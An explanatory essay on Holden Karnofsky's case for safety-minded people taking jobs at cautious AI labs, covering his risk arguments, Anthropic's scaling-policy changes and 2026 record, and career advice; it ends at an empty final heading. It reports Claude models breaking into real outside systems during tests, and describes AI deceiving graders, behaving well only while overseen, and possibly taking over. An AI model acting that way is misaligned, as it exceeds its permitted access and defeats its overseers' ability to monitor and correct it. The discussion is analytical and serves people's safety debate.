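# Holden Karnofsky's case for safety-minded people taking jobs at cautious AI labs

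## Karnofsky, the Cold Takes posts and the view of AI risk behind them

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose grants have covered pandemics, farm animal welfare and AI safety. In 2022 and 2023, he argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that very powerful AI might arrive soon and go badly wrong, and that an AI company that was both a leader in the field and careful about the risks could greatly improve the odds. He also advised people worried about AI that they could do useful work in several places, including AI companies, especially in safety and security. Since January 2025, he has worked at one such company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

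### From charity evaluation to Anthropic

GiveWell dates from 2007 and Open Philanthropy from 2014. AI became a priority for Karnofsky only gradually. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he recalled that in 2014 he found the subject interesting but overwhelming, because he could see what money did for global health but not what it would do about AI. He said he changed his mind partly through years of further thinking and partly because of progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks with a great deal of computing power. That progress made it conceivable that existing methods would lead to dangerous systems.

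Karnofsky began publishing the posts behind his career advice in late 2022, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Several explained why AI might become dangerous and why tests might miss the danger. In *Racing through a minefield*, published on 22 December, Karnofsky (2022) then asked what a developer about to build such AI should do. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023) followed on 13 January. The careers post, *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, came out on Cold Takes on 10 February 2023, and a companion piece on what AI companies can do today came out on 20 February.

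On 8 March Karnofsky went on leave to work directly on AI safety, beginning with safety standards for AI companies. He never returned to running the foundation. His co-chief executive took over alone in July, as Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*. A few days later 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, published Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, a three-hour interview that covers the same topics as the posts and adds a lot about AI companies.

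Karnofsky moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, in 2024, and to Anthropic in January 2025. He described his job at Anthropic in July 2025 in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His title is "member of technical staff", as it is for nearly everyone at Anthropic. He reports to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and advises the company on preparing for risks from advanced AI. Much of his work concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published policy tying safeguards to levels of AI capability. He also leads on threat modelling (working out in detail what harms the company should guard against) and helps set security priorities.

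### Why AI might go wrong

Karnofsky starts from transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to automate most of the work that drives science and technology. The reasoning he gave Patel draws on the theory of economic growth. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, which produced more resources, which supported more people, so growth kept speeding up. This feedback loop broke a couple of hundred years ago because people with more resources stopped having more children. AI that could do what researchers do would restore the loop, and whoever owned the hardware could run as many copies as it would hold. On Cold Takes, he thought such AI was more likely than not this century, with a better than 10% chance of it within about 15 years. In Karnofsky (2023), *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, he was a little more urgent, saying that transformative AI might come within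 the decade, though he did not put the chance above 50%.

The danger comes from how developers train these systems, which is largely by trial and error. The system tries something, the training process rewards it or does not, and rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Karnofsky expected that a powerful enough system, trained carelessly in this way, would end up "aiming" for particular states of the world, much as a chess program aims for checkmate. The aims might not be the intended ones, because the rewards will sometimes be wrong. If the people doing the grading are mistaken about some question, they reward the system for repeating their mistake, and so unintentionally teach it to deceive them. AI with aims its developers did not intend is usually called misaligned. Karnofsky thought that systems no more capable than capable humans might be enough to take control of the world if they ran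 in enormous numbers. He was unsure whether they would then kill anyone.

Karnofsky gave four reasons to doubt that developers could catch an AI's bad aims by testing, and he nicknamed each one. Good behaviour is hard to tell from skilled concealment (the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who hid his doping). An AI may behave well while humans hold power over it and stop once they lose that power (King Lear). Early systems may be too weak to show the behaviour that researchers most need to study (lab mice). Nobody has experience of dealing with something far more capable than humans (first contact).

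The lab mice problem has eased. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky pointed to researchers who deliberately build deceptive models in order to study them, and to cases of AIs doing "really sketchy stuff" in fairly realistic tests. The King Lear problem matters more to his argument, and it remains. A company has to train out visible misbehaviour before it can sell a product. But if training teaches a model to behave well only when it can't get away with misbehaving, the product may sell well and still be dangerous. Karnofsky, talking to Wiblin, compared this to financial practices that lower day-to-day risk but increase the risk of rare disasters. This is why he was uncomfortable leaving safety to ordinary commercial incentives, and why he looked for developers who would do more than the market requires.

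Competition makes all these risks worse. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* describes a catastrophe that nobody intends. Warning signs appear, but they are ambiguous. Developers fix the problems they can see while everyone races to deploy, and the world ends up relying on systems whose aims nobody has established. Even AI that did exactly what its operators wanted could lead to disaster if the wrong people controlled the most powerful systems.

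Karnofsky told Wiblin that he was not an AI expert and that the substance of his more hopeful scenarios came from researchers such as Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman. He also rejected both the view that humanity is certainly doomed and the view that it will certainly be fine. His career advice depends on this middle position, because if catastrophe were certain, or safety easy, it would hardly matter which company was ahead or who worked there.

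### Cautious and incautious developers

*Racing through a minefield* distinguishes cautious developers, who take the risk of misalignment very seriously, from incautious ones, who want to deploy AI for their own gain and give little thought to the danger for everyone else. It compares AI development to a race across a minefield in which a single mine can endanger all the runners. A cautious developer who goes too fast may set off a mine, but one who goes too slowly may let a careless developer get there first. In Karnofsky's view, staying out of the race does not help either, because incautious developers would then have the most powerful systems. He hoped that cautious developers would together remain strong enough to "contain" the rest, by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by limiting the damage when they did. He found the situation nerve-wracking even on the optimistic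 assumption that safety takes only about 10% more effort, since among many developers some would not make the extra effort.

If AI can pack hundreds of years of technical progress into a few months, it matters who has powerful AI first, because a developer a few months ahead is in effect centuries ahead. Karnofsky told Wiblin that what the developer uses the systems for then matters. It could use them to study how dangerous later systems might be and help make them safe, to build still bigger systems as fast as possible, or to make money from some unrelated product. A developer that chose safety might get the equivalent of thousands of years of human alignment research in a few months. Karnofsky said he hated this idea in some ways, because it relies on untrusted systems to help make AI trustworthy, but he thought it could work.

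Karnofsky warns in the posts that the distinction between cautious and incautious developers is easy to abuse. He wrote on Cold Takes that people get more excited about helping the good guys win than about avoiding an outcome that is bad for everyone, and that they tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are. A developer deciding whether to deploy will find it easy to believe that its own systems are safer than its rivals'. Any company can call itself the cautious one, so all of them can use the argument for getting ahead at the same time.

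Karnofsky has also become more pessimistic about getting AI developers to slow down together. In 2022 he worried, among other things, that two companies might both want to go slowly but hurry for fear of each other, and he suggested that they might strike a deal or even merge. In July 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that this kind of mutual fear explained almost none of the problem. He said too many developers either did not believe in the risks or did not care about them, and would not slow down if others did. If he is right, agreements among cautious developers achieve less than he once hoped, and more depends on who is ahead. He still thought that no one could get the risk really low without government policy.

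### The four measures

Karnofsky named four things that could reduce the risk.

- Alignment research tries to produce AI that is powerful and has no unintended aims. Karnofsky did not need today's techniques to work indefinitely, only for long enough that early safe systems could help to find better ones.
- Standards and monitoring would commit developers to test for danger and to hold back any system that fails. Part of the appeal is commercial, since a company that cannot sell a model until it passes has a financial reason to do the safety work.
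- A successful, careful AI project is a developer that is among the leaders and also puts reducing risk first. It could warn the world about dangers it finds in its own systems, lobby for sensible rules and spend its money and its best models on safety research, although Karnofsky conceded that success and care are "arguably contradictory", which makes such a lab hard to recognise.
- Strong security protects a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Whoever copies the weights has the model and can train its safeguards away.

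The four depend on one another. A careful developer's lead is worth little if an incautious one can steal its work, and being careful puts a company at less of a disadvantage when standards bind its competitors too. Karnofsky was not equally keen on all four. When he took leave, he chose to work on standards, which he thought had the most potential relative to what anyone was then doing. He told Wiblin that "it's not a ringing endorsement" of careful AI companies, and that he did not want people to take him as saying they should start one.

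### The conflict of interest

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, co-founder and president of Anthropic and a former OpenAI employee. He disclosed this in a footnote to the careers post on Cold Takes, along with her shares in both companies and the fact that OpenAI was a former grantee of Open Philanthropy. The same footnote lists Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI as AI labs with alignment teams.

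Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He sat on it until 2021, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). The foundation disclosed at the time that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. Its case for the grant resembles the later case for careful labs. It argued that organisations at the frontier would probably be essential for doing safety research, making that research respectable and shaping policy, so it was worth having influence inside one. Anthropic did not yet exist, so the idea cannot have come from owning shares in it. But Karnofsky already had these personal ties, so the 2017 page does not show what he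 would have thought without them.

In reply to a reader's question about his leave, Karnofsky said that Amodei had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and none of her OpenAI equity. A year later, a commenter on Karnofsky (2024), *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, asked about selling the shares. Karnofsky answered that there was no immediate plan to divest in full, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that as the husband of the company's president he could not claim to be impartial even without them. He added that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that the policies he argued for would, if anything, lower the value of the shares.

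In the 2023 interview, Karnofsky declined to tell listeners which company to join and said that "you certainly shouldn't trust me if I give the recommendation anyway". Wiblin and Harris also had a connection to declare, because Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. Two years later, when Karnofsky was an Anthropic employee, Wiblin estimated the family's stake at tens, conceivably hundreds, of millions of dollars and asked whether it biased him. Karnofsky called the concern "totally legitimate". He said that he had never cared much about money, that he did not expect anyone to believe this, and that people should consider how his views might be distorted when weighing what he says. He also thought that AI companies could do a lot of good without having pure incentives.

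A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. Anyone can examine the claims that a few months' lead could matter enormously or that stolen weights would undo a developer's caution, and these claims would be just as strong coming from somebody with no shares. The conflict matters more where readers have to take Karnofsky's word, as when he says that Anthropic cares most about safety or reports what people in the industry say in private. It may also affect what he emphasises, such as which objections he discusses fully, and readers cannot detect that by checking each step of his argument. His candour helps readers to discount what he says, but they still cannot know by how much, since a person can sincerely not care about money and still be biased. The judgement that a particular company is careful therefore needs support from people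 who have no stake in the company.

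## What makes an AI lab cautious

For Karnofsky, a successful, careful AI project has to be at the frontier and also put reducing risk first. If a careful company falls far behind, it has no dangerous models to learn from and little influence over the companies that have them. Being at the frontier isn't enough either, because Karnofsky was worried about leading companies that don't care about the risks.

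A cautious lab at the frontier would have better models for safety research and could find dangers before anyone else had comparable models. Its warnings would carry more weight, and so would its lobbying for regulation that it would have to follow itself. It could also decide who used its systems and for what, and make deals with rivals, who have more reason to bargain with a competitor than with an outsider. By 2025 Karnofsky was less hopeful about deals but still positive about lobbying. He told 80,000 Hours that politicians often want to know how a policy will affect business, which gives companies an advantage even though non-profits seem more neutral.

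The two conditions, success and caution, conflict. Holding a model back for more tests costs revenue, and a company with less revenue finds it harder to build the next model. Karnofsky compared this to walking a tightrope. He wrote much more about caution than about success, because he expected companies to pursue success anyway and had no special insight into how to achieve it. A few years before joining Anthropic, he was not sure anyone could manage both. He thought Anthropic might have to choose between becoming irrelevant and acting like everyone else. By July 2025 he believed it was managing to be both successful and cautious, though he added that this might not last.

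### The 2023 checklist

Karnofsky wrote the Cold Takes post *What AI companies can do today to help* for people at AI companies and anyone curious about them. Outsiders can also use it as a checklist for judging a company.

- Alignment research: the company hires for its safety teams, gives them real power, steers its best flexible researchers towards them and finds ways to work with outsiders. Karnofsky's reason was that the field was still at a very early stage and powerful AI might not be far off.
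- Safety standards: the company writes down in advance what would count as a dangerous system and what it will do if it finds one. Anyone who then wants to deploy an unsafe model has to argue against the company's own rule. Newer companies may feel some pressure to adopt similar rules, and governments may eventually turn them into law.
- Security beyond commercial need: normal business security won't stop a well-funded spy agency from stealing a model's weights. Better protection could take years to build, so the company has to start before it needs it.
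- Avoiding hype: Karnofsky's default view was that the fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers a lab puts out, the better. Excitement brings in money and careless competitors, and leaves less time to prepare.
- Governance that permits unprofitable choices: shareholders could sue a standard corporation for refusing to deploy a profitable AI, even one that might cause a global catastrophe. A company can instead become a public benefit corporation, which has more freedom to consider society at large, or put a non-profit in control.
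- Deciding in advance when to stop: the company works out when it would stop training more powerful models, whom it would tell, and what it would do with AI that could do most of what humans can. It also chooses staff and investors who will back costly decisions.
- Public and internal commitments: a company that has said how it would handle a hard case is more likely to do the right thing when profit points the other way. Karnofsky thought these commitments should generally be non-binding, because nobody can predict the future in enough detail to write good binding ones.

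Karnofsky called his view of hype a best guess. Some people thought it was too late to avoid hype, and he replied that the media move on quickly and that investment still had a lot of room to grow. Others argued that hype helps society see what is coming, but he feared people would instead conclude that AI is powerful and that they should be the ones to build it. He admitted that a lab needs some publicity to recruit and raise money, so it can hardly avoid trading off caution against success over publicity.

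Karnofsky was less enthusiastic about some things that companies present as public-spirited. He didn't think stopping people from making pornography or misleading images did much about the largest risks. He also had doubts about open-sourcing models, because he thought it could add to hype and make safety standards harder to enforce. He used harsher wording in the copy he posted on LessWrong in 2023, calling the practice mostly negative, or at best neutral, for the risks that concerned him most. He also thought companies generally shouldn't try to get governments to pay more attention to AI. When a reader objected that governments have at least some incentive to serve the public, Karnofsky answered that involving them too early had big downsides as well.

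The post also offers a test for any decision that a company says is for the good of humanity: "Could this same decision be justified by just wanting to commercialize successfully?" A chatbot that avoids abuse and chaos is easier to sell, so making one is little evidence of how the company would behave if safety were expensive. The test covers only motives, and Karnofsky did not think motives were all that mattered. If a company acts responsibly for the sake of its reputation, that at least shows enough people care about AI risk to make the reputation worth having.

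Karnofsky wrote that he could name more than one company that had made a serious effort on each item, so by his own account, a serious effort on any single item was not enough to set one company apart even in 2023. He declined to name the companies because he didn't want an argument about whom he had included, which leaves readers to apply the checklist themselves.

### The 2025 version

Two years later, Karnofsky gave a simpler account of what only a frontier company could do. It could develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. It could gain a reputation for responsibility that helped it recruit, forcing competitors to become more responsible too. And it could tell the world how its models behaved, which is useful whatever competitors do.

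His example of a cheap measure was Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Anthropic needed a lot of work to make them function at all, and then more to make them cheap enough for other companies to use. He compared the approach, which aimed to make things better even if they were still not good, to a campaign for hens. Advocates funded by Open Philanthropy had pressed food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs, and the companies agreed quickly because it didn't cost them much. He estimated that they had kept about half of those promises, maybe more.

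This is in tension with the commercial test of 2023. The measures most likely to spread are those that cost little or even improve the product, and they are the weakest evidence of a company's motives. Training models on human ratings of their answers has spread through the whole industry, and Karnofsky acknowledged that some people take this as proof that it was never about safety. A job-seeker therefore has to ask separately whether a measure reduces risk and whether it shows that the company would accept a serious loss to reduce risk.

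Informing the world is easier to check, because the company has to publish something. Karnofsky helped write one such document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It describes the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released it with an independent review by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI.

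In the 2025 interview, Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether people could trust Anthropic after OpenAI, in Wiblin's view, had failed to keep many of its early promises. Karnofsky said that anyone relying on a single pledge or a clever governance structure was likely to be disappointed. He suggested looking at everything the company had done, giving more weight to its decisions than to its words, and comparing it with other companies that are trying to win. He thought outsiders could do this from the news. He said those who couldn't, or didn't want to, should trust no AI company, and that they could still do good work on AI safety.

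This is sensible advice, but it makes it hard to say what would count as failure. With 20 good decisions on the list, a supporter can excuse almost any single bad one. Comparing a company only with its competitors also doesn't show whether the best of them is good enough. Karnofsky, who knows Anthropic's founders very well, said he felt comfortable making the judgement. Most job-seekers have less information, though they also have less reason to judge a lab generously.

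### The cost of safety

Wiblin also raised the most obvious objection, that building the best models is so hard and expensive that a company in a race may have little left for safety. It could hire many worried, well-meaning people and still use nearly everything it has to keep up with competitors.

Karnofsky called this "a completely legitimate concern" that he still had. But he thought safety work could offset part of the disadvantage it created. Many of Anthropic's best people were there because they wanted the company to do this work, and having better people gave it an advantage that it could use to do more for safety. He also thought some measures were expensive to invent but cheap to use, as solar power became competitive after years of subsidised research. When Wiblin pointed out that competition was getting fiercer, Karnofsky agreed that it might eventually override everything else.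 He didn't know whether Anthropic would still be at the frontier in a few years, and said people could change what they were doing if the situation changed.

The reply works for cheap measures but does not help much with expensive ones, such as protecting weights from the best-equipped governments. Anthropic had to deal with expensive measures in 2026. The recruiting advantage also lasts only while people believe the company is different.

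### Anthropic's changed policy

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required models with dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, to be harder to misuse and steal. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if it could not provide these safeguards. Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the most demanding safeguards are now recommendations to the industry.

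Anthropic (2026) said its old policy had led it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. But it had been hard to tell whether a model had reached a given capability level. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, and it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had also been slow to act. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

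GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies two justifications for the new policy. One is that if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. The other is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Karnofsky led the work on version 3, and he had explained his thinking to 80,000 Hours seven months earlier. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR and others, and he said they had never been meant as promises to stop regardless of what competitors did. METR's original proposal let a company continue if its rivals were going ahead with equally poor protections, provided it was open about this. The policies were supposed to push companies to prepare and to give regulators something to build on. He thought they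 had partly succeeded. Anthropic's security team, for instance, got more staff after saying it could not otherwise meet the new requirements. But he thought the policies worked best when the goals were "tough and ambitious but doable", and he wanted to get rid of "this unilateral pause stuff". He also said some companies had made commitments they would not have kept.

Critics thought Anthropic had broken its promises. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to proceed if that would be dangerous, and notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them. He can therefore explain what he and METR intended, but not what Anthropic's leaders led their staff and recruits to expect.

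The argument about bad incentives seems right to me as far as it goes, but it cuts both ways.

If a strict rule would tempt Anthropic to misjudge its own models, outsiders have reason to be wary of its judgement on other matters where a lot of money is at stake.

Judged by the 2023 checklist, version 3 does better on safety standards, because Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, submit it to outside reviewers. But it does worse on deciding in advance when to stop. In 2025 Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said that no level of capability should by itself decide whether to stop. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause would achieve, and whether the world would take it as a serious warning or laugh and carry on. That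 may be wise, but nobody outside Anthropic can check in advance whether the company will follow such a rule.

### Anthropic's record in 2026

METR has reviewed several parts of the new risk reports and repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusion while criticising its evidence. In May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but said that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

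The October review covered misalignment, which is closer to Karnofsky's main worry. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

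This is mixed evidence on alignment research and standards. A company that cared only about its image probably wouldn't have invited the criticism. But if the risk is low mainly because the models are weak, that finding will stop being reassuring as they improve. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the risk low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. Avoiding acceleration, which is on the checklist, conflicts here with informing the world.

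Anthropic has also published a good deal that reflects badly on it. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic missed one case in its first search and found it while gathering records for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, the company also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological filters that it had not noticed at the time.

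People who look at the whole record, as Karnofsky advises, still disagree about it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports an exchange between Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin listed nine complaints, including $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the changes to the scaling policy, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. He also objected to a letter to Congress that said the break-ins were best understood as the result of a faulty setup, a claim Anthropic later walked back. Amodei answered with sacrifices that Anthropic had made for safety, such as supporting California's AI safety law, filtering biological questions very strictly, delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He conceded that Anthropic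 could have handled some of the matters Calvin raised better, but defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that these were significant sacrifices, though he thinks that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice. He considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

On 30 November Amodei announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. These decisions are relevant to security, alignment research and the willingness to make unprofitable choices. Commercial interest does not easily explain them, although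 a reputation for caution has commercial value. The direct benefit looks tiny, since the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

In September, Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, to improve safety. That could mean that competition to be responsible is working, or that both companies were reacting to the same recent incidents.

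### What a non-binding commitment can tell a job-seeker

A commitment that a company can rewrite is weak evidence of what it will do when keeping it would require major sacrifices. Anthropic loosened its policy before reaching the levels at which the policy would have required the largest sacrifices. Someone who took a job there mainly because they believed the company would stop at a certain point was relying on the wrong thing, and Karnofsky says he would never recruit anyone on that basis.

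Such commitments are more useful for catching a company that falls short. Anthropic said it would publish risk reports at least every six months, and the second came out on time. It calls the goals in its new safety roadmap "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress on them. Failure would be clearer on some goals than on others. Anthropic could launch "moonshot" security projects without making anything more secure, but it has also said it will develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. A job-seeker can ask how that work is going and whether anyone outside the company has checked it.

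## Safety and security jobs at AI labs

Even if a company is careful, working there may not be the best way to help. In a February 2023 careers post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky listed eight kinds of work, five of them mainly outside AI companies.

| Kind of work | Whom Karnofsky thought it suited | Where the jobs are |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research and engineering | People with technical ability, not necessarily in AI | AI companies, universities, non-profits |
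| Information security | Security experts, or people willing to start in junior roles, probably outside AI | Mainly AI companies |
| Other jobs at AI companies | Generalists, with "major pros and cons" | AI companies |
| Advising governments | Generalists who can wait a long time to have an effect | Government, think tanks |
| Politics | Generalists who know which politicians they want to help | Campaigns, polling |
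| Forecasting | People with a strong record of predictions, perhaps part-time | Forecasting organisations |
| "Meta" careers | Various people, including generalists | Groups that help others learn about the risks and find useful jobs |
| Projects with little guidance | People who read the description and recognise themselves at once | New organisations, or ones that do not exist yet |

The last row includes the safety standards he would soon take leave to work on. He wanted people to work out what would show that AI was becoming dangerous, what restrictions should follow, and what a company should have to demonstrate before anyone loosened them. He also hoped independent organisations would audit AI companies and teach their board members about the risks.

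Karnofsky named two non-profits, the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, as examples of places to do safety research. He sat on the boards of both, and Open Philanthropy funded both, so not all of his personal ties favoured companies.

### The recommended roles

Karnofsky saw three broad ways alignment researchers might succeed. They might learn to read a system's aims directly from its internal workings, which he called digital neuroscience. They might limit a system, for instance by keeping certain information out of its training or giving it only short-term aims. Or they might use AI systems to criticise and supervise one another. He was most enthusiastic about research that tackled the reasons tests can miss danger, and sceptical of research that looked good only if those problems went away. The jobs were hard to get, but he had seen people move from physics and other fields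 and do well very quickly. The field needed engineers as well as scientists.

Threat assessment is the study of how dangerous AI systems could become. Karnofsky thought people too often confused it with work on making them safer. He compared it to giving mice cancer to study treatments. Researchers would deliberately train a model to deceive people, see what kind of training produced the deception, and test whether existing safety techniques removed it. This carries some risk, but he thought it better to encounter deceptive AI while it was still bad at deceiving than to produce it by accident in a very powerful system. A clear demonstration might persuade governments and companies to be more careful. The research might also show that the threat was low, but he thought that was harder to establish because new risks can appear as systems improve.

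Work against misuse is meant to stop people from using an obedient AI to build biological weapons or spread propaganda. Karnofsky expected companies to do the easy parts anyway, since they need products they can sell. He thought extra people would matter more later, when even very rare misuse could be catastrophic.

Karnofsky gave security unusual prominence, and thought it plausible that one more good person in security would help as much as one more in alignment. Newcomers can learn from a large community of security professionals, most of whom don't work on AI. In the interview Wiblin and Harris published that July, he regretted that Open Philanthropy had not pushed security harder. He wasn't sure whether effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, should have made security their top priority instead of alignment, but he thought giving the two equal priority would probably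 have been better than what they did.

### Why a careful lab would need these people

Karnofsky never explained in one place why a careful lab needs staff who worry about AI. Readers can piece together an argument from his posts and interviews, but he did not state every step.

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued for partnerships between big AI companies and outside researchers, because good alignment research might one day require the most capable models, which would be extremely expensive and controlled exclusively by those companies. An independent organisation could vet the researchers, help with their security and work out intellectual property agreements. The need for these models also sounds like a reason to join one of the companies, but he came closer to arguing for that in the July interview, when he said that a top lab would be one of the first places to look for people good at measuring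 whether a system is dangerous.

Karnofsky said that AI companies had a lot of trouble finding good security staff, especially people who could balance protection against the need to get work done.

Another step in the argument is that a company can make sacrifices for safety only if its employees accept them, since researchers who think it is giving up too much can join a competitor. This step is an inference, but Karnofsky comes close to stating it in his 2023 checklist for companies, where he recommends choosing staff who will back such sacrifices. In a footnote to the careers post, he wrote that employees can also make harmful decisions difficult. He expected a backlash from staff and the public if an organisation went ahead with something its advisory board had warned against.

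Finally, caution should help a company hire people who care about risk. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that refusing to self-regulate would put off potential employees, and by 2025 he considered recruitment one of the main ways a careful company could influence its rivals. But he also told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it slowed down, partly because they could more easily recruit people who wanted to be at the frontier and win. Caution can therefore drive recruits away as well as attract them, particularly if it causes the company to fall behind the frontier.

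Together, these steps make a better case for security jobs than for research jobs, because a good security recruit is hard to replace. If someone turns down a research job at a company that already attracts many worried researchers, the job may go to a person with much the same concerns.

### Fit, judgement and exhaustion

Karnofsky warned that most people working on alignment consider a lot of other people's work useless at best. A newcomer shouldn't write off the field over a few bad projects, or assume that a project helps because it's called safety research. He suggested setting aside perhaps a day every few months to think about how one's own work could help and how it could fail.

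Few of the jobs on Karnofsky's list let people only follow instructions and apply narrow skills. He therefore advised readers to form their own views of the risks, or to work for an organisation whose leaders they trusted. Trusting the leaders is riskier at an AI company than at a university, because an employee who is wrong about them may be helping to build something dangerous.

He also told people not to work themselves to exhaustion. Some people he had met thought they had to work around the clock because so much was at stake. He thought this was bad for their judgement and mental health, and recommended finding a nice job and working about as hard as they would at any other.

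In the 2023 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky illustrated fit by comparing two people with similar profiles. One is an accountant who is thriving, picking up skills and contacts, and ready to work on AI as soon as an opportunity comes up. The other has forced themselves into alignment research, where they do mediocre work and barely keep their job. Karnofsky thought the accountant had the higher expected impact.

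This depends on the accountant eventually moving to a suitable AI job. Suppose the accountant would do ten times as much good there as the mediocre researcher. The accountant then comes out ahead only if the chance of finding and taking such a job is better than one in ten. The numbers are invented, but they show why Karnofsky stressed being able to walk away from a successful career. He admitted that this gets harder as a career goes on, and advised people to build the money, relationships and confidence to do it. Even an accountant who does move may be too late if the switch takes ten years and the important decisions about AI come within a few.

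### New openings in 2024 and 2025

There was less reason to wait by January 2024, when Karnofsky wrote in *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* that it had become easier to point to concrete jobs, including some for people who knew little about AI. The jobs were demanding, but they had fairly clear goals and were at well-developed organisations. Software engineers seemed especially valuable.

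He listed the UK AI Safety Institute, three fellowship programmes leading to policy jobs in Washington, METR, and three AI companies (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic). At the companies, he pointed to jobs in alignment research and in implementing policies such as the Responsible Scaling Policy. He mostly looked for organisations with a strong AI focus and at least ten openings on 80,000 Hours' job board, and did not select them by their safety records. He added METR, which was smaller, because he advised it and knew it well.

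Many of these jobs served Karnofsky's plan for safety standards. Researchers would design tests for dangerous abilities, and companies would try out the standards in their own policies until governments could enforce them internationally. People at companies, testing organisations and government departments would all work on parts of this system.

In July 2025, after joining Anthropic, Karnofsky was even more enthusiastic. He told 80,000 Hours about 39 projects he wanted to see happen, counting only those he had happened to come across. They included training AIs to work as alignment researchers, deciding how to treat models that might have welfare, and preventing anyone from planting hidden loyalties in a model during training. Security work now meant guarding against sabotage as well as theft. Safety work had once been mostly theory and persuasion, with little feedback, but people could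 now often tell whether they had solved a problem. There was work for lawyers and operations staff as well as machine learning researchers. He thought anyone interested who hadn't tried to get a job in AI safety should at least take a look.

That is compatible with telling people not to force a poor fit, since they can look for a job without committing to take it. His view of companies had changed more. In 2023 he treated them as one of several places to work, but in 2025 he argued that a company like Anthropic would be the best place for many people, because only a competitive frontier developer can reduce risk in some ways. He did not advise everyone to join Anthropic, since he still thought that outside groups had their own advantages and could do just as much good. By then he worked at Anthropic, and his family had a large stake in it.

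### Leaving and joining

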